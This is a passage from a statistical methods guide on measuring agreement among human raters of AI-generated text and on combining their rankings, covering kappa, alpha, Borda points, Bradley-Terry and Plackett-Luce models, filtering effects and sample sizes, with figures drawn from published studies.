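For accuracy, with 78% observed agreement and 50% expected, this gives 0.56, the same as tau, because without ties tau is pair agreement corrected for a 50% chance level.

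*Weighted kappa* also accounts for the size of a disagreement, usually by squaring the gap between two scores. This suits ratings, where 1 against 5 is a worse mismatch than 4 against 5, but it suits graded choices less well. On Nvidia's preference scale, −1 means the first answer is slightly better, 1 means the second is slightly better, and 3 means the second is much better. If the gaps are calculated from these numbers, −1 against 1 counts as the same size of disagreement as 1 against 3, even though only the first pair of raters picked different winners. A study that mainly needs winners should also report how often raters picked the same one.

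*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the average disagreement about the same text with the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole study:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing judgments and any number of raters. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the collection of ratings behind Nvidia's earlier preference data, used weighted kappa instead because its 1,000 or so raters seldom judged the same texts. Alpha was designed for that situation, so either measure would have been defensible.

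*Rank-biased overlap* works down two lists and checks at each depth what share of the texts appear in both. Depth 1 covers only the top text, depth 2 the top two, and so on:

overlap score = (1 − *p*) × sum over depths *d* of *p*^(*d* − 1) × (texts in both top *d*) / *d*

A smaller *p* puts more weight on the top of the list. Koo and colleagues set *p* to about 0.8 for their lists of 13 texts. With that setting, swapping the top two texts lowers the score about 140 times as much as swapping the bottom two. Two random orders of that length would average about 0.31, and identical orders would reach only 0.95 under the formula as printed. The study's six workers averaged 0.54, a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

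### How ties change the figure

To calculate *W*, tied texts each get the average of the places they share, so two texts tied for first each get 1.5. Without a correction, ties lower *W* even when raters agree completely. If all three raters tie A and B, then put C third and D last, the uncorrected formula gives 0.90 instead of 1. The correction subtracts *m* × (*t*³ − *t*) from the denominator for every group of *t* tied texts in each rater's list, which brings *W* back to 1. Tau has a similar corrected version, called tau-b. With rank-biased overlap, it is not obvious which of two tied texts belongs in the top five, so another measure is better for a study with many ties.

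For pairwise verdicts, researchers have to decide how to count cases where one rater declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Patwardhan and colleagues counted these as half an agreement in *GDPval*. They scored a verdict as 1 if the model's work won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's work won, then subtracted the gap between two experts' scores from 1. Under this rule, agreement between the two researchers in the study by Ma and colleagues would have been 67%, compared with 44% when only identical verdicts count.

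Half credit also changes the agreement expected by chance. If both sides win equally often and a share *t* of verdicts are ties, the expected agreement is (1 + *t*²)/2. *Ideation Arena* (2026), a study in which experts compared model-written research ideas, reports a chance level of 51.3% for novelty, where 16% of verdicts were ties, which matches the formula. If only exact matches counted, chance agreement would be about 38%.

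The experts' agreement in a biology pilot was 0.500 on novelty and 0.522 on feasibility. In a physics pilot, it was 0.625 on novelty and 0.532 on feasibility. If the pilots used the same scoring and had a similar share of ties, only the physics novelty figure is clearly above chance.

Lopsided results raise the agreement expected by chance much more. If a model loses 80% of comparisons with no ties, two experts who assign verdicts at random in that proportion will agree 68% of the time. In *GDPval*, agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work was easier to tell apart from the professionals'. That is plausible, but the lopsided results would have raised agreement somewhat anyway.

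They also argue that kappa and alpha are less directly applicable because the verdicts 0, 0.5 and 1 are ordered. But weighted kappa and the ordinal form of alpha are designed for ordered scores, and either would have corrected for chance agreement.

### A separate figure for each criterion

In the four-answer example, pooling the three accuracy rankings with the three fluency rankings, as if six people had answered one question, gives a *W* of 0.23. Six random rankings would give 0.17 on average. Answer D came last for accuracy but near the top for fluency, so pooling makes a difference between criteria look like disagreement between raters. Averaging the separate *W* values for accuracy and fluency avoids this problem but hides which criterion the raters agreed on less.

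Agreement can differ widely between criteria within one study. In the final *HelpSteer2* data, weighted kappa was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity.

Kappa can be low even when raters understand the criterion the same way. It corrects for chance agreement, and two raters will often match by chance when nearly every text gets the same mark. Coherence marks in *HelpSteer2*, for example, were mostly high, averaging 3.64 out of 4. If two raters agree on 90% of texts, kappa is 0.80 when each calls half of the texts coherent, but only 0.44 when each calls 90% of them coherent. Reporting the spread of marks alongside kappa shows whether the marks were this uneven.

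### What published studies report

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement in two collections of paired chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of 10,000 pairs and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the answers in each of 12,000 pairs. The researchers used all the original ratings, including those Nvidia had filtered out, and inferred each rater's preference from the gap between the two scores.

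*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between people who rated checklists for judging research reports. A language model, a multi-step agent and an agent with web search each wrote checklist items. People rated the items for relevance, clarity and verifiability, and they rated the soundness of any plan for checking the report's reasoning. *W* measures how far the raters agreed on the order of the three methods. The paper's significance levels imply about six raters.

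The table lists these figures alongside others from studies described earlier. The InstructGPT figures come from Ouyang and colleagues, who also measured agreement among a second group of contractors who had produced no training data.

| Study | What raters judged | Raters | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | A model's work against a professional's | Experts in the occupation | Share, half credit for ties | 71% |
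| InstructGPT | Answers to the same prompt | Contractors who made the training data | Share | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Answers to the same prompt | Other contractors | Share | 77% |
| Ma and colleagues | Research proposals | Two researchers | Share of identical verdicts | 44% |
| Koo and colleagues | Lists of 13 answers | Six crowd workers | Rank-biased overlap | 0.54 |
| *DREAM* | Three methods of writing checklists | About six people | Kendall's *W* | 0.58 to 0.86 |
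| MultiPref | Pairs of chatbot answers | Four per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | Gaps between two ratings | Three to five per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.39 |

The InstructGPT and *GDPval* figures are the easiest to compare, because each is the percentage of judgments that matched, with around 50% expected by chance. However, the texts were very different, and the studies may have treated ties differently.

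The two kappa values use the same formula, but MultiPref's raters compared answers directly, while HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer. The HelpSteer2 figure would probably have been higher with direct comparisons. When Nvidia's raters compared largely the same pairs directly, their kappa before filtering was 0.49, though they could not choose a tie.

The *DREAM* figures can't be compared with the 0.78 for accuracy in the invented example. *DREAM* also reports a *W* of 0.78, for verifiability, but with six raters that corresponds to an average Spearman of about 0.74, compared with 0.67 in the example. More importantly, its raters were effectively ranking three methods, each represented by many checklist items, and they could have disagreed far more about single items than about the methods. Ben Avraham and colleagues attribute the lower values, 0.58 for relevance and clarity, mainly to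 the two methods without web search, whose items were often too similar to rank consistently.

An automatic judge can agree with the average of two experts' scores more closely than the experts agree with each other, even if it is no better than they are, because averaging removes some of each expert's errors. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, warns of this in its own comparison of automatic judges with two experts. A fair comparison would also measure each person against the average of the others.

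The same study shows how uncertain agreement figures can be. The two experts' weighted kappa on one quality was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.85. Researchers can estimate such an interval by repeatedly drawing whole sets at random from their data and recalculating the figure each time. They should draw sets rather than pairs because the pairs within a ranking depend on one another.

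### How filtering raises agreement

Keeping only the most similar ratings can produce perfect agreement even when the raters choose at random. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two texts, at least three will make the same choice. A researcher who keeps only the three most similar choices will therefore always find 100% agreement.

Nvidia used a milder form of this selection. In *HelpSteer2*, three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The researchers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most. The vendor also clarified the instructions, reviewed the ratings, and removed those from people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped the pairs on which the remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. In all, they and the vendor excluded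 roughly half of the ratings.

| Criterion | First ratings | After changes and selection | Final data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Some of the increase between the first two columns may be real, because clearer instructions should help people judge the same way. The table can't separate that improvement from the effect of choosing the most similar ratings.

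The later preference data show the effect of selection more clearly. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.489 for the raw choices. Kappa rose to 0.843 when they kept the three most similar choices per pair and dropped widely split pairs, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose choices averaged out to no preference. The whole increase came from selecting which answers to count, since no rater changed an answer.

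*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports agreement of 0.890 overall, ranging from 0.857 for the multilingual part to 0.897 for code. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control, and the removal of outliers. Agreement in the earlier project jumped from 0.489 to 0.843, so it would be unwise to read 0.890 as a measure of how often skilled people agree.

Filtering can also mislead researchers who reuse the data. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether strong preferences in HelpSteer3 are more reliable than weak ones. They held out one rater's choice, kept the cases in which the other raters all preferred the same answer, and checked whether the held-out rater agreed. The held-out rater agreed 96.35% of the time when the others' preference was weak, and 100% of the time when it was moderate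 or strong.

The 100% agreement results from Nvidia's filter. The three remaining scores for a pair can't be more than two points apart, so two raters can prefer different answers only if one chose −1 and the other 1. If any rater chose 2 or 3, the filter would have discarded an opposing score as an outlier or removed the pair. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the 100% doesn't mean everyone agrees in HelpSteer3. Their idea that stronger preferences are easier to reproduce is reasonable, but testing it properly would require the unfiltered scores.

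Filtering out items with low agreement is easier to justify for training data, where conflicting examples may make training less effective. In a study that compares systems, it removes the prompts on which people differ most. Excluding raters who disagree with the others can also remove the only one who checked a date and found it wrong. Missing a planted error is a better reason to exclude a rater, since the researcher knows the right answer. A study that removes judgments should report how many it removed and the agreement before and after.

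### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things from a text. More training and checking can reduce mistakes, but training can't determine whether a short answer or a detailed one is better for everybody.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading pairs on which raters had preferred different answers. They left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, which left 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

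The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 such pairs in each collection. Three of the researchers then labeled another 50 pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. The table lists the most common ones.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
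| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not from raters' mistakes. For example, people on average prefer longer answers, but individuals differ in how much detail they want, so a study can show both a length bias and frequent disagreement about length.

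The evidence for this conclusion is indirect because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers instead of asking the raters. A difference in length, such as 356 words against 53, is easier to notice than a false claim, so the table may understate errors. A rater may also have preferred the short answer because the long one contained a mistake the researchers missed. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6. Their study makes a strong case against treating every disagreement as a mistake, but the exact share of disagreements due to each cause is less certain.

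Lasting differences between raters can also divide them into groups, with more agreement within each group than between groups. Koo and colleagues published the overlap score for each pair of their six workers. Workers 1 and 2 scored 0.69 with each other, and the other four averaged 0.57 among themselves. Pairs with one worker from each group averaged 0.49, and all of them scored lower than any pair within a group. The overall average of 0.54 doesn't show this division. The groups may have weighed fluency and agreement with the reference answer differently, since the instructions didn't rank these two criteria, or one group may have read more carefully.

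Researchers can find out whether a disagreement comes from a mistake by showing each rater the other's written reason and asking both to judge again. A rater who learns that a text gives the wrong dose of a drug will usually change their ranking, but one who prefers a shorter answer has no reason to. Researchers should still calculate agreement from the original rankings, because the new ones are not independent.

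### What 71% agreement says about accuracy

If every pair has one correct order, agreement between raters can be used to estimate how often they are right. Suppose each rater is right with probability *p*, all pairs are equally difficult, and raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The 71% agreement in *GDPval* then gives a *p* of about 82%. A majority of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them make the same mistake. This is a rough illustration, since the *GDPval* figure includes half credit for cases where only one expert calls a tie.

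Comparing an automatic judge with a majority of raters can mislead. On the same numbers, if the judge is right 82% of the time, just like each rater, and its errors are independent, it would agree with a single rater in 71% of cases but with a majority of three in 77%. It would therefore seem more accurate than the raters.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that all pairs are equally difficult. If 42% of pairs were obvious and everyone got them right, while everyone guessed on the other 58%, two raters would again agree 71% of the time. But each rater would be right in only 71% of cases, and so would a majority of three, since combining guesses doesn't make them more accurate. The researcher can tell these two situations apart only by looking at how agreement varies from pair to pair.

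Raters' judgments often aren't independent either. Three people who don't check facts may all choose the more confident answer, and three who paste the texts into the same chatbot may all submit its ranking. Either group would agree almost perfectly even if its ranking were wrong. Ouyang and colleagues' second group of contractors, who hadn't been screened, agreed more often (77%) than the group that had passed a screening test (73%). The gap may have an innocent explanation, but high agreement doesn't prove that raters worked carefully.

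If raters have different tastes, there is no correct order for the formula to recover. Two raters could then agree on overall preference 71% of the time without either making a mistake, because their preferences differ in the remaining cases. The 82% makes sense only for a criterion such as accuracy, where someone could in principle establish which rater was right.

### Asking the same rater twice

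Repeat judgments help separate careless answers from settled opinions. If a rater gives a different order the second time, their opinion was weak or they weren't paying attention. If two raters each repeat their order but disagree with each other, they probably have different standards, though one may have made the same mistake twice.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tested this by having people rate the similarity of two model-written answers on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they saw some of the pairs again in reverse order.

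| Kind of similarity | Same rating both times | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 |

The changes were much smaller than the 0.92 points that Tang and colleagues found for ratings of factual consistency, although the task was different. The raters were also paying attention, since they gave pairs of identical answers the top score in 46 of 48 judgments and never went below 4.

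The raters agreed with one another more on form than on meaning, but each rater was at least as consistent over time when rating meaning as when rating form. This suggests that they disagreed more about meaning because they had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, not because they were careless. The numbers are small, however, so the true repeat rate behind 16 out of 24 could be anywhere from about 47% to 82%.

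With enough repeats, researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement between raters is noise. Let *s* be the share of pairs on which raters repeat their own choice, and *q* the share on which two raters' settled preferences are the same. If all pairs are equally difficult, then:

agreement between raters = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *s*)

If raters repeat their own choices 80% of the time and agree with each other 71% of the time, *q* is 0.85, so their settled preferences differ on about 15% of pairs. If they instead repeat their own choices only 71% of the time, *q* is 1, and inconsistency explains all the disagreement.

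To check raters' consistency, it is enough to show each rater about one set in ten again, some days later, with new labels and a new starting order. Repeating a set within the same session mainly tests memory. The researcher can calculate tau between a rater's two orders of the same set and compare it with the average tau between different raters. The researcher should do this separately for each criterion, since a rater may be consistent about accuracy but not about fluency.

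## Combining rankings across raters and criteria

A study has to turn its raters' separate rankings into a result, however well the raters agree. The clearest way is to combine the rankings within each criterion first, then decide whether to merge the criteria. Readers can then see how each text did on, for example, accuracy and fluency before anyone weighs one against the other.

### Borda points

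The simplest method gives a text one point for each text that a rater ranked below it, and half a point for each tie. These are Borda points, named after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In a list of four, first place earns three points and last place none. The three raters in the invented example produce these totals:

| Text | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
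| C | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 8 |

A text can earn at most 9 Borda points for a criterion, because it is compared with three others in each of three rankings. Text A earned 8 points for accuracy, so it won 89% of its comparisons. Borda points always give the same order as average places, and calculating them requires no software or assumptions about how raters decide.

The weakness of Borda scores is that they depend on which other texts are in the set, so adding a weak system to a study can change which system comes first. Suppose three of five raters rank three texts P, Q, R, and the other two rank them Q, R, P. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, Q gets 7 points and P gets 6, although three of the five raters prefer P to Q. If the researcher had left out R, which nobody ranked first, P would have won.

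### Strengths from pairs

Borda points are also unfair when texts are compared with different opponents. Suppose raters compare system X with a weak system, Z, 30 times, and X wins 24. They also compare X with Y ten times, and Y wins six. X wins 70% of its comparisons and Y wins 60%, but only X was compared with the weak system.

The *Bradley-Terry model* corrects for this by giving each text or system a strength, *s*, and assuming that:

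P(A preferred to B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

This is the formula that developers use to fit reward models, with *s* in place of e^*r*. A program finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Only their ratios matter, so researchers often scale them to add up to 1. In the example, Y is 1.5 times as strong as X, and X is four times as strong as Z. Y therefore ranks first, and the model predicts that it would beat Z in six of seven comparisons, even though no rater compared the two directly.

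When every rater ranks the full set, each pair of texts is compared equally often, so Bradley-Terry gives the same order as Borda points. Bradley-Terry is most useful when raters see only some of the texts, as with the overlapping sets recommended for long lists.

The basic model has no place for ties. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, use an extended version:

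P(A preferred to B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B) + ν√(*s*(A) × *s*(B)))

The chance of a tie is the last term in the denominator divided by the whole denominator. If two texts are equally strong and ν is 0.5, that chance is 20%.

Both versions assume that each text has the same strength for every rater, and that comparisons are independent given those strengths. If half the raters want detail and half want brevity, the model fits an average of their preferences that describes neither group.

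### Strengths from whole lists

The *Plackett-Luce model* works on lists directly. It assumes that a rater picks the best text from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. The chance of the order A, B, C, D is:

P(A, B, C, D) = *s*(A)/(*s*(A) + *s*(B) + *s*(C) + *s*(D)) × *s*(B)/(*s*(B) + *s*(C) + *s*(D)) × *s*(C)/(*s*(C) + *s*(D))

With strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this comes to about 13%, compared with 4% if raters ordered the texts at random. With only two texts, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) shows.

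According to *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023), both models rest on Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one text over another don't depend on which other texts are available. This assumption can fail when two texts are nearly identical. Suppose raters choose A and B equally often, and the researcher adds a text almost identical to A. Both models then predict that each text will come first a third of the time, but raters may well still choose B half the time and split the other half between A and its near-copy. This could easily happen in a study that includes two versions of the same chatbot.

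For fluency in the four-text example, D ranks first in both models with a strength of about 0.70, and A ranks second with 0.22 or 0.23, followed by B and C. For accuracy, D lost every comparison, so its best-fitting strength is zero. That would mean D could never win, which three rankings are too few to establish. A penalty that pulls extreme strengths back toward the others addresses this problem. PlackettLuce, a free package for the statistics program R, includes such a penalty and also accepts ties anywhere in a list, as *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) describes.

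The methods can disagree even when everyone ranks the same full set. Suppose four of seven raters rank three texts X, Y, Z and the other three rank them Z, Y, X:

| Method | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Plackett-Luce strength | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Borda and Bradley-Terry put X first, as would a majority vote on each pair. Plackett-Luce puts Y first, because every rater chose it right after their favorite, while X came last in three lists. This result depends on the assumption that raters pick the best text first and work down. If we assume they pick the worst first and work up, the same formula ranks Y last. Many people probably do start with the worst text, or place the best and worst before the middle, so the best-first assumption may be wrong.

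When each rater ranks all the texts, Borda points are a sensible main result, with Plackett-Luce as a check. If the two methods give different orders, the researcher should look for groups of raters with opposite tastes before choosing an order. When raters rank only partial or overlapping sets, the main result should come from a model such as Plackett-Luce.

### Weighing the criteria

Adding each text's points for accuracy and fluency gives A 14, B 9, D 8 and C 5. This treats the criteria as equally important, which is also a choice of weights. The order changes as fluency gets a larger share:

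| Share of weight on fluency | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 36% | A, B, C, D |
| 36% to 55% | A, B, D, C |
| 55% to 80% | A, D, B, C |
| Above 80% | D, A, B, C |

The exact boundaries are 4/11, 6/11 and 0.8. A stays first unless fluency has more than four fifths of the weight, so people who care much about accuracy can accept A as the winner even if they disagree on the exact weights. The order of B and D is much less secure. It depends on the weights, and if rater 3 had ranked D above A for fluency, B and D would have tied at equal weights.

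Fixed weights work well when the texts have a known use. A hospital choosing a model to write discharge letters can decide that accuracy matters four times as much as fluency, and everyone can see how that weighting affects the final ranking. The researcher should set the weights before seeing the rankings and publish a table like the one above.

A criterion's stated weight may not match its actual influence on the total. If raters tie nearly every pair on a criterion, as they did on safety in the seven-language study by Mikhailov and colleagues, that criterion hardly affects the total, whatever its weight. And if fluency, clarity and conciseness are separate criteria but raters judge them much alike, good style counts three times.

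### Minimums and overall judgments

With weighted criteria, enough fluency can make up for any number of errors. The researcher could prevent this by setting a minimum standard, such as no serious factual errors, and ranking only the answers that meet it. If D failed, it would be excluded despite its smooth style, and the other three would rank A, B, C on fluency.

A strict minimum on a criterion is the better rule when failing that criterion makes a text unusable. But raters must then also answer a yes-or-no question, because a ranking doesn't show which texts pass. A strict minimum can also exaggerate small differences, since a text just below it gets no credit. When comparing systems, it is more practical to cap each system's failure rate, for instance at 2% of its texts.

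A separate overall question lets raters decide how much each criterion matters. They can consider things that fixed weights miss, such as an error that matters only because the reader will act on it. This suits a study of what users prefer. It works less well when raters miss factual errors, because they then unintentionally give accuracy too little weight in the overall verdict.

The researcher can also report a *partial order*, which ranks one system above another only if it does better on every criterion, instead of naming a single winner. A beats B and C on both accuracy and fluency, and B beats C on both, so any scoring rule that rewards the two criteria will put those three in the order A, B, C. D is the worst on accuracy and the best on fluency, so its place depends on the rule, and readers can apply their own priorities. But someone who has to buy one model may get no answer, and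 with many criteria hardly any system will beat another on all of them.

### Comparing text generators without weights

In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) found that 88.0% of papers on text generation from 2024 reported several measures separately, but only 7.6% combined them in a real multicriteria analysis. They propose *generalized stochastic dominance*, which extends the reasoning about A, B and D to many prompts.

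The method considers every scoring rule that is consistent with the data. If a text is at least as good as another on every measure, a rule must not score it lower. Where the size of a difference on a measure is meaningful, the rule must also reflect that size. One system dominates another if its average score over the prompts is at least as high under all such rules. The systems that no other system strictly dominates form the *front*, which may contain anywhere from one system to all of them.

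Garces Arias and colleagues applied this to 50 openings from Wikipedia and news articles. Each opening had six continuations of equal length, one from the original human text and five generated by Qwen 2.5 7B with different decoding strategies (rules for picking each next word). Two of the researchers rated all 300 texts from 1 to 5 without seeing their source. The third measure was Q\*Text, an automatic score that combines coherence, diversity and predictability.

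The human texts had the highest average on all three measures. The two raters gave them averages of 3.08 and 3.44, compared with 2.70 and 2.68 for the best decoding strategy. The tests gave significant evidence that none of the five strategies dominates human writing. This is a weaker conclusion than the averages suggest, since it doesn't establish that human writing is better. It is also fragile, because it would hold if one of the 50 prompts came from an entirely different source, but not if two did.

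The approach is useful for ranking studies because it treated the two raters as separate measures, so one person's 4 didn't have to equal the other's. It doesn't remove weights entirely, however, because Q\*Text is a weighted formula whose weights the researchers had tuned to match earlier human ratings.

The companion study, *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, shows how much information a single ranking can leave out. It covered about 1.86 million texts generated by 354 combinations of model and decoding setting, scored automatically for coherence, diversity and predictability. For each prompt, one combination beat another only if it scored better on at least one measure and worse on none. On the Wikipedia prompts, the Bradley-Terry model with ties gave the top four combinations strengths of 0.047, 0.037, 0.035 and 0.030, so they appear clearly ordered.

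Garces Arias and colleagues then treated the results for each of the 1,314 Wikipedia prompts as a partial order and looked for the most typical one, much like a median. In that order, none of the four systems beat any other. The measures contradicted each other in most comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry order was based on the minority of prompts where they did not. They recommend Bradley-Terry when a user needs a complete order, and the partial-order method when some systems can be left unranked. The partial-order calculation quickly becomes too slow as systems are added, so they used it on only four.

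### Why pairs from one ranking count for less

Every total and strength above is an estimate that would change with a different sample of prompts or raters. Researchers give a margin of error to show by how much, but many calculate it from the number of pairs, which makes it too narrow.

If a rater ranks A above B, A is probably near the top, so the rater is also more likely to have ranked it above C. This holds even for raters who order texts at random. In a random list, A beats C half the time, but two thirds of the time when we already know that A beat B. For random lists of *n* texts, the true margin for a text's share of wins is √((*n* + 1)/3) times the margin from treating the pairs as independent:

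| Texts in each list | True margin divided by the margin from pairs |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 1.83 |
| 13 | 2.16 |

InstructGPT's developers kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training because those pairs are not independent. The organisers of the E2E challenge grouped systems by recalculating the ranking 200 times from randomly drawn pairs. This method ignores any dependence between pairs, so some boundaries between groups may be less certain than they look.

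The dependence does little harm to the estimates. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) shows that fitting Bradley-Terry to pairs taken from the lists still estimates the strengths properly. Researchers can therefore use the simpler model if they calculate the margin of error another way.

### Resampling prompts and raters

The most practical way is to redraw whole sets, as for agreement figures, but here the researcher should redraw the raters too. If all raters ranked all prompts, the steps are:

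1. Draw prompts at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original study.
2. Draw raters in the same way.
3. Take each drawn rater's complete rankings for the drawn prompts on every criterion, counting repeats.
4. Recalculate the final result, including any weights or minimums.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

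The repetitions also show how often each system comes first, which is easier to explain than a margin on a strength.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested what happens when researchers ignore that the same rater judged many items. They took real ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness, and simulated two models, one slightly worse by design. They then compared the models' accuracy using the *p*-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. One dataset had 123 people who all rated the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value was 0.045 when the simulation followed each rater across conversations, but 0.019 when it drew new raters for each conversation. Ignoring which ratings came from the same person therefore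 made the evidence look stronger than it was.

In another dataset, a fixed group of people rated each batch of 20 comments. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. A ranking study organized in batches should therefore draw whole batches first, then prompts and raters within each one. The exact figures won't carry over to rankings because these were ratings of single items. But ranking studies also reuse raters many times.

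Resampling raters works badly when there are very few. With three raters, one draw in nine consists of the same person three times. A study that small should resample only the prompts and state that its margin of error applies to these three raters, not to people in general.

### How many judgments a study needs

For a comparison of two systems, the number of judgments depends mainly on how close they are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a rule for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level:

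judgments needed ≈ 2.63 / (preference rate − 0.5)²

| Raters prefer the better system | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 55% | 1,052 |

The rule counts only independent judgments with a winner. If 30% of verdicts are ties, the study has to collect about 1.4 times as many judgments as the rule gives. Close contests are common. Among pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 judgments that had a winner, 17.6% were within 10 percentage points of an even split. The paper also proves that when the difference between models is spread thinly over many kinds of prompts, no method of allocating judgments among prompts helps much.

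It suggests estimating the preference rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In its example, a pilot of 50 gives 56%, which implies that the study needs 731 judgments. But that estimate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true rate could be 50% or 65%. It is safer to decide what difference would matter in practice and plan enough judgments to detect it. If the study then finds no significant difference and had too few judgments to detect one, the report should call the comparison underpowered rather than call the systems equal.

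### More prompts or more raters per prompt

A fixed budget can buy one judgment on each of 300 prompts or three judgments on each of 100. The uncertainty in a system's average score has roughly three parts:

variance ≈ (variation between prompts / prompts) + (variation between raters / raters) + (remaining noise / total judgments)

An average of 300 judgments is less precise if they cover 100 prompts, with three judgments each, than if they cover 300 prompts, with one each. The variance from differences between prompts is three times as large with 100 prompts, while the variance from noise is the same because the total number of judgments is the same. If prompts and noise vary equally and we leave out differences between raters, the margin of error is 41% wider with 100 prompts.

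In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used machine translation at Google to test whether it is better to rate more documents or to have more raters per document. Three professional translators marked errors in every system's translation of each of 181 documents, with 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. The researchers drew smaller simulated studies from these data and checked how often a repeat study put systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rater per document than with two raters per document on half as many documents.

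Stability also improved greatly, roughly doubling for German, when the same person judged all systems' versions of a document. A ranking study gets this benefit automatically because each rater sees the whole set.

The translators often disagreed about how the systems ranked on a single document, but much less about how they ranked overall. Kendall's tau between two translators' rankings averaged 0.40 on a single German document and 0.69 over all the German documents they shared. For Chinese, it rose from 0.29 to 0.85. Low agreement on single documents therefore doesn't rule out a dependable ranking of systems, provided there are enough documents.

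Pandita and colleagues recommend the opposite, more raters per item, and cite two other 2026 studies that support this. However, they and Riley and colleagues had different goals. Several of Pandita and colleagues' measures test whether a model reproduces the whole spread of people's opinions on a comment, which a single rating can't show. In their safety data, 40 to 100 ratings per conversation gave the best results. Riley and colleagues only wanted to rank the systems, and they warn that their advice may not apply to less experienced raters.

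Neither choice makes up for having too few raters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows that, for reward models, some error remains when the number of raters is fixed, however many examples each rater judges. This error is the middle term of the formula above, which shrinks only as the number of raters grows.

Researchers who want to rank systems can reasonably assign one rater to most prompts and three or more to perhaps a fifth of them to measure agreement. Across the whole study, it is reasonable to use as many different raters as they can train properly. A study of how readers' opinions differ needs several raters on every prompt.

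### Testing several criteria

Each extra criterion adds another chance of a false finding. If two systems are equally good on five unrelated criteria, there is a 23% chance that at least one test at the 5% level shows a difference. With four equally good systems, comparing all six pairs on five criteria takes 30 tests, and the chance would rise to 79% if the tests were independent.

Holm's correction limits this risk to 5% for the whole group of tests, even if the criteria are correlated. The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its limit. If five criteria give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, the limits are 0.010, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.050. The third *p*-value exceeds its limit, so only the first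 two of the four results below 0.05 count as significant.

Naming one main criterion before the study avoids most of the multiple-testing problem. The researcher tests that criterion at the full 5% level and presents the others as exploratory.

### What to report

To repeat a ranking study, other researchers need the following:

- **Texts:** the prompts, the exact model versions, dates and settings, any length limits, and any edits to the outputs.
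- **Raters:** how many there were, how the study recruited, trained and paid them, and what they knew about the subject.
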